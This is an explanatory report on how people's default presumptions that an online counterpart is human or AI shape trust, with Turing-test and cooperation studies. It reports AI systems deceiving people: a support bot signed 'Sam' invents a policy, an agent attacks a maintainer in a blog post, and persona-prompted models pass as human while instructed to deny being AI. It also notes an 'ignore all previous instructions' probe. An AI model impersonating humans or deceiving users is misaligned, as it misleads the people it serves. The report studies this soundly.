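# How default presumptions about whether a counterpart is an AI shape trust and deception

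## What a default presumption about a counterpart is

People who communicate by text message, email or phone cannot see each other, so they have to assume something about who or what they are dealing with. For most of the internet's history, nearly everyone assumed it was a person. That assumption is now sometimes wrong, because conversational AI systems can pass for people, and both ordinary companies and scammers use them. What people presume about an unidentified counterpart affects whom they trust, who can fool them, and how they treat the real people they meet.

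An episode from April 2025 shows the presumption at work. Customers of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that the service logged them out whenever they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and got a reply, signed "Sam", describing this as expected behaviour under a new login policy. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that "Sam" was an AI system that had made up the policy. Users spread the story on Reddit and Hacker News, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot", and according to eWeek he later attributed the logouts to a security update.

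The customers who believed Sam had probably never asked themselves whether Sam was a person. The email was signed with a first name and came from a support address, which was enough for them to assume that a person had written it.

### Presumption and base rate

A default presumption is what someone assumes about whether a counterpart is a human or an AI before seeing any evidence from the interaction. In calculations, it is the prior probability p that the counterpart is an AI. Until something shows otherwise, someone with a human default assumes an unidentified counterpart is a person (p near 0), while someone with an AI default assumes it is an AI (p near 1). Values in between are also possible. For example, someone who thinks both are equally likely has a p of 0.5 and no default.

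Under this definition, the presumption can depend on the setting but not on evidence from the conversation. The same person may expect a bank's chat window to be run by software at two in the morning and a reply to an advertisement for a used bicycle to come from a human.

The base rate is the actual share of AI systems among the counterparts in a given setting. The presumption is a belief, so it can differ from the base rate. For example, a customer might put the probability of an AI counterpart at 0.05 on a support line where software answers nine messages in ten.

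### Three questions that suspicion runs together

People who ask "Am I talking to a bot?" are often also worried about whether the counterpart is honest and whether a person is responsible for what it does.

In the Cursor case, Sam was an AI. The invented policy looks like an error, since nobody at the company seems to have wanted customers to believe it, but the human name did mislead people about what had written to them. A person did take responsibility for the email, but only later, when Truell corrected it in public.

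A counterpart can also be human and dishonest, like a romance scammer who types messages by hand, or an AI and honest, like an automated assistant that says what it is in its first line and then quotes the correct refund rule. Even when people know that a counterpart is an AI, they may not know who is responsible for it. The Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta describes such a case in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. The post openly said that an AI agent had submitted the code, but the agent's operator stayed hidden and never had to take responsibility.

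DiResta distinguishes between an agent that passes itself off as a person, one that carries out tasks someone has handed over, and one that makes decisions in that person's place. Learning that a counterpart is an AI doesn't show which of these it is doing. It also reveals little about whether the counterpart is honest, although people often assume it reveals more.

### Four cases

On the first question alone, a counterpart may be a person or an AI, and may appear as either. That gives four cases.

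| Case | What it is | What it appears as | Where a default leads people wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest human | Person | Person | Under an AI default, people take a real person for an AI (false suspicion) |
| AI that discloses | AI | AI | Nowhere, if people notice and believe the disclosure |
| AI that impersonates | AI | Person | Under a human default, people take an AI for a person |
| Human posing as an AI | Person | AI | Under an AI default, people have no reason to doubt the pose |

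An AI system may impersonate a human by claiming to be one when a user asks, or its deployer may mislead people without any such claim by giving it a human-seeming name, manner and job title. Sam is an example of the second kind. The table has no row for the human swindler, who lies about money or affection but really is a person. Presuming by default that a counterpart is an AI would give some protection against machines that impersonate humans, but none against these swindlers.

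### Truth-default theory

The human default resembles what Timothy Levine of the University of Oklahoma calls the truth-default, which communication researchers have studied for decades. In Levine's account, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger they do not even consider doubting it. Levine first saw this as a flaw in human reasoning but came to regard it as useful, because communication could hardly work if people doubted every sentence, and most people are honest most of the time. It also means that a competent liar usually succeeds.

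*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reviews experiments in which suspicious judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more true statements, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Whether suspicion helps therefore depends on how common and how harmful deception is in a given setting.

Levine's favourite illustration involves deception about identity, which is close to the subject of this report. Psychologists often plant assistants in their experiments who pretend to be fellow participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them. People asked outright to sort lies from truths are right around 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. The planted assistants go undetected because nobody has raised the question of whether they are who they claim to be.

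The human default works in much the same way, but one step earlier. Truth-default theory is about statements, and a counterpart seldom states that it is human, so people assume it is until something seems off. DiResta describes a group chat in which a member had let an AI agent reply from his account. The agent's writing style differed noticeably from its owner's, and when someone asked, it admitted at once to being a bot. Without that difference in style, the question might never have come up.

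Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival to Levine's view that people simply do not consider deception. Chris Street's adaptive-lie-detector theory holds that people who lack reliable cues make an educated guess, based on their knowledge that most communication is honest. That guess is much closer to a prior probability. The difference matters as AI spreads. If people guess from what is common, they should gradually become more likely to presume that a counterpart is an AI as they learn how many AI systems are in use. But if the possibility of an AI simply does not occur to them, they could know the figures and still take the next stranger for a person.

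*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports a related experiment, about who wrote a message rather than who is conversing. In November 2024, 647 American adults read an email from a fictional "Alex": a thank-you note to a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter, or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. One group learned nothing about how Alex had produced the email. The other groups read that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had generated the whole text, or that it could be either. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

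Readers who believed Alex had written the email gave an average of 0.39, and readers who believed a chatbot had done it gave −0.94. Those who had heard nothing gave 0.43, statistically the same as for a human author. Those who had heard that it could be either gave 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this last score as a mixture of the two certain ones, weighted by probability:

I_U = (1 − p) × I_H + p × I_AI

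I_H and I_AI are the scores for a known human author and a known AI author, and I_U is the score under uncertainty. Solving for p gives 19.4%. The same calculation for the readers who had heard nothing gives a p of about zero.

So merely mentioning the possibility moved people from not considering AI to giving it roughly one chance in five. That fits Levine better than Street, because these readers already had general knowledge of chatbot use. On average they thought that 32% of Americans used chatbots at least weekly to write or edit messages, and 46% of the readers had done so themselves in the previous two weeks. It is harder to say whether 19% was too low, because the share of people who sometimes use a chatbot doesn't tell us how many emails are written entirely by one, and some readers may have rated Alex lower simply because they disliked not knowing.

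Some evidence suggests that the truth-default is weaker online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis covering more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But to count such errors, researchers have to ask people to judge whether information is true, and on Levine's account, asking already switches the default off.

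### Why the human default was reasonable

Levine defends the truth-default on the ground that people are mostly honest, which is unlikely to change quickly. The human default rested on the difficulty of imitating a person, which was less durable. DiResta writes that for thirty years people online assumed a human was at the other end of most exchanges, and that the bots they did meet tended to be primitive and easy to spot. Platforms added obstacles, such as puzzles that people could solve more easily than software, or a requirement to provide a telephone number. Anyone who wanted to deceive a stranger through a long, responsive conversation had to do the typing or pay someone else to do it, so the human default was correct even when the counterpart was a swindler.

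A little arithmetic shows why checking was seldom worth the trouble. Suppose that mistaking an AI for a person costs a loss L, and that a perfectly reliable check costs c. Checking pays only when p × L is greater than c. If one counterpart in a thousand is an AI and the mistake would cost £50, a check is worth at most five pence, less than the bother of an awkward question. If one in five is an AI, it is worth up to £10. (The figures are invented.)

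Many people had also never heard of social media bots, so they had little reason to suspect one. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Most Americans have heard about social media bots*, 34% of Americans had heard nothing about them and only 16% had heard a lot. The default has since persisted even though the conditions that justified it no longer hold. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) notes that language models have brought the price of a convincing, human-sounding bot account close to zero.

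### Where people are unsure

The best evidence on where doubt arises comes from *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The study mainly measures whether AI models disclose that they are AI, but it began with a survey of 503 UK adults in March 2026. Of these, 62.6% could recall an occasion when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI.

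Nearly all of these occasions were mundane. Of 315 accounts, 90.2% concerned customer service, often in retail or banking, while 4.1% concerned social media and 1.0% dating. Because few of the survey accounts involved dangerous situations, the researchers added 50 Reddit threads in which people discussed such doubts, many of them about dating and scams. They then sorted the reports into three settings based on what the deployer wanted, what the user knew at the start, and the consequences of a mistake.

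- **Service automation.** A company uses AI to serve customers without saying so clearly. Its aims broadly match theirs, the customers do not know at the outset, and the stakes are usually low to moderate.
- **Adversarial deception.** Someone uses AI to mislead people for gain, through a fake dating profile or a financial scam, for example. The victims do not know, and the stakes are usually high.
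- **Consensual immersion.** People knowingly talk to an AI companion or a role-play character, and their awareness of what it is may fade over time. The stakes are moderate.

A default presumption matters most in the first two settings, where the user doesn't know at the start whether the counterpart is an AI. In the third, the user knows at the start but may later forget or doubt it. In some of the Reddit threads, users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, wondered whether real people were typing the replies. That would be the fourth case, a human posing as an AI, but the users' suspicion does not show that it happens.

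The 90% figure needs careful interpretation. *RealityTest* suggests that fraud and impersonation came up rarely because they are rarer in the population. That is likely, but the question also missed some of these cases because it asked about moments of doubt, and a victim whom an AI fooled completely would have none to report. The survey shows when people doubt their presumption that a counterpart is human, which may not be when that presumption does the most harm.

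### Has the AI default become general?

No 2025 or 2026 survey found for this report shows that most people now presume an online stranger is an AI. Pollsters have mostly asked other questions.

Pollsters have asked how often people think they see AI output. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), 80% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 said they saw it at least sometimes, and 20% said always. Global Strategy Group's *The “Dead Internet Theory” Is Looking Less Theoretical* reports that 59% of US voters believe AI often shapes the content they encounter. The same article repeats an estimate that bots produce more than half of web traffic. That traffic includes software that fetches pages and never talks to anyone, so the figure is not the chance that a stranger is a machine, though people sometimes quote it that way.

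Other surveys measure uncertainty. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,500 adults in five countries by Malwarebytes, a security company. The share who could no longer tell real from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. People who cannot tell the two apart may still assume that a human made what they are seeing.

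The closest evidence of general suspicion is a YouGov poll of more than a thousand Americans for ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*. When unsure about content, 12% said they assumed it was fake and 2% that it was real. This doesn't establish the new default of scepticism that ZINE infers, because the question covered only content people already doubted. Even then, 52% said they would look for verification and 23% that they would ignore the item and move on.

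One poll suggests that people still presume by default that they are dealing with a human. In January 2026 the consultancy Public First polled 2,004 UK adults for *The Inhuman Internet* (2026), and 68% said they had come across AI content that they first took for real or human and later found was not. Of those, 73% had done so within the past month. People who presumed AI from the start would not keep making that mistake. The poll's sponsor, Tools for Humanity, sells a way to prove that one is human and gains from public alarm, but this answer does little to support the idea that everyone already suspects everyone. Still, 75% of respondents said they would prefer to deal only with verified real people.

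Few survey questions are about counterparts rather than content. ClarityCheck, a vendor with its own interest in the matter, reported in a press release that 41% of the users surveyed said they had taken steps to confirm that someone they met online was human. These users may have checked only once, so the figure doesn't show that they presume every counterpart is a machine.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some callers to telephone support have something like an AI default. Frank Landymore reports in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* that Jessica Lindsey, who takes calls for American Express at the outsourcing firm Concentrix, told Bloomberg that callers regularly demand a real human or ask whether she is an AI. Many callers to such lines have just dealt with a recording or an AI system before a person picks up, so they have good reason to expect another machine.

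## Why conversation rarely overturns the presumption

When a caller starts out suspecting that a support agent is an AI, the agent's answers should strengthen or weaken that suspicion. How much depends on how differently people and AI systems talk, and on whether the caller can notice the difference. In experiments with text chats, people notice so little of it that they should usually end a conversation about as suspicious as they began.

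### How evidence should change a presumption

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A presumption p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Evidence E from the conversation then multiplies the odds:

odds after E = p / (1 − p) × P(E | AI) / P(E | human)

The final fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence would be from an AI with how probable it would be from a person. Evidence equally likely from both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the presumption unchanged. Moving from a presumption of 10% to an even chance takes a ratio of 9.

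The evidence can be a single cue, such as a spelling mistake or an instant reply, or the overall verdict someone reaches after chatting for a while, which is what experimenters usually record. Two rates measure the accuracy of these verdicts. The hit rate H is the share of AI counterparts that people call AI. The false-alarm rate F, or rate of false suspicion, is the share of real people whom they call AI. The likelihood ratio of the verdict "AI" is H / F.

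A high hit rate proves little by itself, because anyone can get one by accusing everybody. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study all kinds of yes-or-no judgments, deals with this by separating a judge's ability from the judge's leaning. It assumes that every conversation leaves an impression somewhere on a scale from human-like to machine-like. The impressions that people make form one bell curve on this scale, and those that AI systems make form another. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

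d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. A judge who leans neither way is right about 69% of the time at d′ = 1 and about 84% at d′ = 2. The judge's leaning is the point on the scale beyond which the judge says "AI".

### Teammates who might be AI

Most experiments warn people that an AI may be present, but Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave no such warning in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They placed 786 adults in three-member text chats, many of which included one or two AI agents. Each group spent ten minutes ranking survival gear after a plane crash, debating what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or inventing a film plot. Participants knew only that they would be working with other participants, and humans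 and AIs alike had neutral pseudonyms. The agents had instructions to write short, casual messages with occasional mistakes, and to deny being an AI if anyone asked.

Afterwards the participants labelled each teammate, which produced 1,572 judgments.

| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

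The hit rate was 0.317 and the false-alarm rate was 0.276. That gives a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been guessing. These rates count "not sure" answers in the totals, but leaving them out barely changes d′. Yan and colleagues looked for a minority of good detectors and found none. Age, education, personality and knowledge of AI were unrelated to how well people did.

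Dividing 0.317 by 0.276 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 for the verdict "AI", and the same table gives about 0.94 for "human". Someone who treats such a verdict as evidence, for instance when it comes from a friend who has chatted with the stranger, should revise their presumption as follows.

| Presumption that the counterpart is an AI | After the verdict "AI" | After the verdict "human" |
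|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 50% | 53% | 48% |
| 80% | 82% | 79% |

Two people who start at 10% and 80% and then hear the same verdict still disagree almost as much as before. The experiment's results fit the formula. AI agents made up 44% of all teammates and 47% of those whom participants called AI. The conclusion does not depend on the exact value of d′. At the top of the confidence interval, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.33, which would raise a 50% probability to 57%.

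The chats did contain better evidence. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on features such as word choice, tone and timing, then tested it on groups not used in training. In groups of two people and one AI, it identified the AI 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The AI teammates used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "but"), a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and a more conversational style.

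When participants explained why they had called someone an AI, they tended to mention fast replies, surface fluency or repetition that sounded scripted. Reply speed did not help them tell AIs from people in the mixed groups, and across the whole experiment the AI teammates replied more slowly than the people did. Participants also took a conversational style as a sign of a person, although the AI teammates wrote more conversationally than the people did.

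The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of agents that all ran on one of two sets of instructions, while the participants had no examples. Its success shows that the evidence was in the text, but not that an ordinary reader could learn to see it.

Yan and colleagues interpret their result as a truth-default for human identity, of the kind described in the previous section. That fits the ten minutes of chat, when nobody had mentioned that a teammate might be an AI. It fits the verdicts less well, because the final questionnaire did raise that possibility, and participants then judged 28% of the real people to be AI. The figures therefore come from people who had just started to wonder, whereas someone who never wondered would have a hit rate of zero.

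### When to call a counterpart an AI

A probability does not settle how to treat someone, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let q be the probability of an AI after the conversation. Treating the counterpart as a person then has an expected cost of q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing an AI. Treating it as an AI has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of falsely suspecting a person. Calling it an AI is the better choice when

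q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_false

or, rearranged,

q / (1 − q) > C_false / C_miss

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the odds before the conversation multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Moving the earlier odds to the other side gives the threshold:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_false / C_miss)

If the presumption is 10% and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the conversation has to supply a ratio of at least 9 to justify calling the counterpart an AI. If missing an AI is ten times as bad as mistaking a human for one, perhaps because the stranger is asking for money, the threshold drops to 0.9. In the experiment, even the verdict "human" had a ratio of 0.94, so a person in this position should treat every such stranger as an AI, however human the conversation seemed.

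For people who read conversations as poorly as these participants did, the conversation should rarely change the decision. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it matters only when p, the presumed probability that the counterpart is an AI, is between about 47% and 52%. Whatever they conclude from the conversation, they should treat the counterpart as a person below that range and as an AI above it.

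A higher p lowers the threshold, so a more suspicious person says "AI" on weaker evidence. This raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged. The next table shows this tradeoff under the bell-curve model for judges as weak as those in the experiment and for much better ones.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate at d′ = 0.117 | Hit rate at d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 76% |
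| 28% | 32% | 92% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 83% | over 99% |

If the weak judges became more suspicious and their false-alarm rate rose from 28% to 50%, they would catch 23 more of every 100 AI systems but wrongly accuse 22 more of every 100 people. If only one counterpart in ten were an AI, then among 1,000 counterparts they would catch 23 more AI systems and wrongly accuse about 200 more people. Levine's suspicious judges likewise caught more lies but disbelieved more true statements.

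### Turing tests with one witness

Much of the other evidence on how well people judge whether a stranger is human comes from Turing tests. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In many simpler modern versions, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human.

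Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran this two-party version with conversations of five minutes. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They took real people for people only 67% of the time, so a third of the human witnesses failed. The figure was almost the same, 66%, in an earlier public test that Jones and Bergen (2023) reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*

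On the 2024 figures, an accusation had a likelihood ratio of 46 / 33, or about 1.4, when the AI was GPT-4. That would raise a 10% presumption that the witness was an AI to 13%. The published version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a second round with students and the newer GPT-4o. The students judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time. The likelihood ratio was therefore 23 / 29, or about 0.8, so an accusation was, if anything, slight evidence that the witness was human.

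A third of real people fail a test of being human, which Jones and Bergen attribute to changing assumptions about AI. When machines were poor at conversation, anyone coherent had to be a person. Coherence no longer shows this once interrogators believe that a machine can be coherent too.

In a two-party test, interrogators can start with any presumption. In the 2024 experiment, three of the four groups of interrogators faced an AI, but interrogators said "AI" only about half the time, averaged across the groups. The same reason could also support either verdict. One interrogator was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it answered slowly, as if it had been looking something up. Another was completely certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow.

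Telling judges the true proportion of human and AI responses may not help them much. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges, covering conversation as well as tasks such as captioning pictures. In one version of the language tests, they correctly told judges that half the responses came from people, and the verdicts did not change significantly. Judges in such tests presumably already expect a mixture, so this doesn't show how the same information would affect someone who firmly assumes a counterpart is human.

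### Turing tests with two witnesses

Turing's original design sets the interrogator's starting presumption. The interrogator talks to two witnesses at once, knows that exactly one is a person, and has to choose between them, so each witness starts with a 50% chance of being the AI. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used this design with 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and as human witnesses. They analysed 1,023 games, each lasting up to five minutes.

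Some of the AI systems were given only some background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human.

| AI witness | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
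| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

The same model could lose to real people at seeming human or beat them comfortably, depending on a page or so of instructions. Any deployer who wants an AI to pass as human, including a scammer, can write those instructions.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If it had been indistinguishable from people, they would have picked it half the time, so the witnesses did differ and interrogators misread the difference. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 with this persona would have been more accurate. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare a witness with their own model of how people and machines behave. An AI can match that model of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators even picked ELIZA because they thought no AI would be so rude.

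Interrogators still often mistook the language models for humans when they had more time. In a replication with 205 online workers, every game ran for a full 15 minutes and the typical conversation was nearly three times as long. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, won 59% of its games with the same persona. LLaMa won 56% again, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

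The questions interrogators asked most often were not very useful. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. The most accurate interrogators tried odder tactics, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. Few people tried these, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, although in the 2024 test interrogators who asked them had been right 75% of the time. The two tests differ too much in design for a strict comparison, but a question that works against one model may well fail against the next.

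It is unclear whether people can learn to tell AI from humans more accurately, though ordinary familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to be enough. In the 2023 test, interrogators who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. The later tests by Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowledge of AI or frequent chatbot use. But Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised AI responses better than other judges did.

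The pattern extends beyond English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment. All these tests involve strangers, and imitating someone the judge knows is a different task.

### What these tests can say about daily life

An interrogator in a three-party test knows that an AI is present, can ask anything and has no other task. Most people who chat with a stranger have none of these advantages. If alert interrogators cannot identify an AI, people trying to get a refund are unlikely to identify one from the conversation alone. Jones and Bergen similarly suggested in 2024 that their results were probably a lower bound on how often AI could deceive people in more natural settings.

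In some ways, the tests also make it harder to recognize an AI than it is in daily life. The interrogators saw only the messages, but people outside the laboratory may also know how long an account has existed, who introduced them, or what the stranger looks like on a video call. The interrogators had no money at stake. The AI systems that did best were told to hide what they were, whereas a company's assistant may say openly that it is an AI.

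No such test can measure how often people mistake an AI for a person in ordinary life. That depends on how many AI systems they meet and whether they think of the possibility at all, and the test's design fixes both. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news article about the three-party study, Jones says that people should be "much less confident" that the strangers they meet online are human. The study partly supports this, because it gives people good reason not to rely on how human a conversation feels. But how confident they should be depends mainly on the base rate, which the researchers set at 50% in the experiment.

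### Readers who cannot ask questions

Much of what people read online is conversation between others, such as an argument under a news story. These readers cannot question the participants, and they are worse at telling AIs from humans than people who can. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test to 109 students. The original interrogators had correctly judged whether they were talking to a human or an AI in 64.8% of these conversations, while the students were right 48.6% of the time. The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, and real people only 58%.

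The gap may not be due entirely to the students reading instead of asking questions, because they came from a different population than the interrogators, who had found the test through social media. But the students were about as good as the interrogators at recognising ELIZA and real people. They fell behind only with the GPT models, which suggests that being unable to ask questions did hurt them.

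### AI systems as judges

If people miss evidence that is in the text, software might find it for them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge can fail because the text doesn't contain the information, in which case no judge could succeed, or because the judge isn't using it. They showed 3,824 people, as well as AI models, pairs of short written answers about social situations, one by a person and one by a model.

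When asked to find the AI's answer, people had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to find the human's answer, they had a d′ of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. The answers still contained most of the information needed to tell them apart, because a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could identify the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 reached a d′ of about 2 in both tasks when judging its own kind of text. GPT-4 had judged poorly, mostly choosing its own answer when asked to find the human's.

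These were single answers, and none was written to fool a judge. For a test closer to a real encounter, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party Turing test and asked which conversation in each pair was with a person.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89% | about the same | about the same |
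| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona that fooled people also nearly fooled the language models. GPTZero still worked because it measures how statistically predictable the wording is, which the persona did not disguise. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

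These figures overstate how well someone could check a stranger. The judges were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen such models' output in training. They also always had a real person for comparison. When GPTZero classified one conversation at a time, as is usual in daily life, its accuracy was 77%. If its errors fall equally on people and AI systems, its verdict "AI" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. That verdict would usefully raise a 50% presumption that a counterpart is an AI to 77%, but it would raise a 10% presumption only to about 28%, so nearly three-quarters of the counterparts it flagged would still be human.

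Other AI judges have done much worse. GPT-4 was right about only 36% of the transcripts that Rathi and colleagues gave it, mainly because it mistook people for AI and AI for people. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reports that researchers tested seven chatbots as judges, which identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. Calculating d′ would also require the number of AI participants and the number of people mistaken for AI. The low count might mean that the chatbots could hardly tell people from AI, or that they had a strong human default and said "human" about nearly everybody. Hager and colleagues' judges could not do that, because they had to name one conversation in each pair as the AI's.

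### What is known about base rates

Because conversation changes the presumption so little, it matters a great deal whether the initial presumption is right. But there seems to be no good published estimate of how many of the strangers people talk to are AI systems. Researchers chose the shares in the experiments (44% in Yan and colleagues' teams, 50% in the three-party tests, and 75% among the witnesses in the 2024 test), so they can't be used to estimate the share outside the experiments.

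The share of bots in web traffic does not measure how many conversation partners are AI, because it includes software that never talks to anyone. Traffic figures count requests to websites, so a program that copies a shop's price list every hour may add thousands, while someone who spends an evening chatting with a friend may add few. The traffic share could therefore rise while the share of AI among conversation partners stayed the same, or the reverse.

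Even the share of accounts that belong to AI systems would be the wrong number for many purposes, because some accounts are more active than others. Suppose a hypothetical dating site has 1,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to AI systems. If each of the 990 people starts two conversations a week and each AI system starts 200, the AI systems start 2,000 conversations and the people 1,980. A user who picks a profile at random and writes first has a 1% chance of reaching an AI, but a user who receives an opening message has about a 50% chance that an AI sent it. The two users therefore need very different presumptions.

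Asking people how often they meet AI does not solve the problem either. If a share p of counterparts are AI, the share that people call AI will be

share called AI = p × H + (1 − p) × F

In principle one can solve this for p, the true share of counterparts that are AI. But in Yan and colleagues' experiment, the hit and false-alarm rates, H and F, are only four percentage points apart, so a small change in how often people call a counterpart AI greatly changes the answer. If people called 29% of their counterparts AI, the estimated true share would be 34%, but if they called 30% AI, it would be 59%. Polls of what people think they have encountered therefore mainly measure how suspicious people are. Better figures would have to come from those who already know which accounts are automated, such as companies that run their own support lines.

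## How people treat a counterpart they take for an AI, and what disclosure costs

People can learn little from a conversation about whether their counterpart is an AI, so they mostly act on what they presumed at the start. That presumption matters only if they treat an AI differently from a person. In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be an AI and lie more readily to a machine. But the differences are often small, and in some settings researchers have found none.

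### Changing the label but not the partner

Bots and people behave differently, so comparing how participants treat each doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a partner is a bot. A bot might get less cooperation because it plays badly. Experimenters therefore vary what they tell participants about a partner while the same program chooses its moves.

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

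Thirty participants aged 18 to 29 played 50 rounds against each of three opponents. The experimenters introduced one as a person, one as a program following fixed rules, and one as a large language model, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves for all three. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the "person" and in about 48% with each of the other two. Most of the gap came from the men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the "person", 51% with the "language model" and 42% with the "rule-based program". Women cooperated with the "rule-based program" 53% of the time. Because the study had only 15 men and 15 women, the difference between the sexes needs testing in a larger sample.

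Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, also varied what the partner really was. Their 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds, about half with a person and half with a learning algorithm called S++. Within each half, some participants were told the truth about their partner and others were misled. Participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when told their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. They cooperated more with bots presented as people than with real people, but less with bots they knew were bots.

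Even this design does not hold the partner's behaviour completely fixed, because S++ reacts to participants. Its target payoff falls when they defect, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, so some of the gap over 50 rounds may reflect the algorithm's response to early defections. The first few rounds give clearer evidence of the label's effect. The label made no significant difference in round one, but participants cooperated less with supposed bots in rounds two and three, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves.

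Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, avoided the problem by using single decisions. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. Many participants made two decisions in each game, one that applied if the other participant was choosing and one that applied if ChatGPT was choosing on that participant's behalf.

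| Decision | Person choosing | ChatGPT choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in a stag hunt, where cooperating pays best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common option when both players want to match | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when proposing how to split a sum | 4.81 | 4.53 |

A real person received the other player's earnings even when ChatGPT made the choices, so participants who were less generous to ChatGPT were being less generous to a person. When ChatGPT was choosing, participants also expected less kindness and said afterwards that they cared less about equality.

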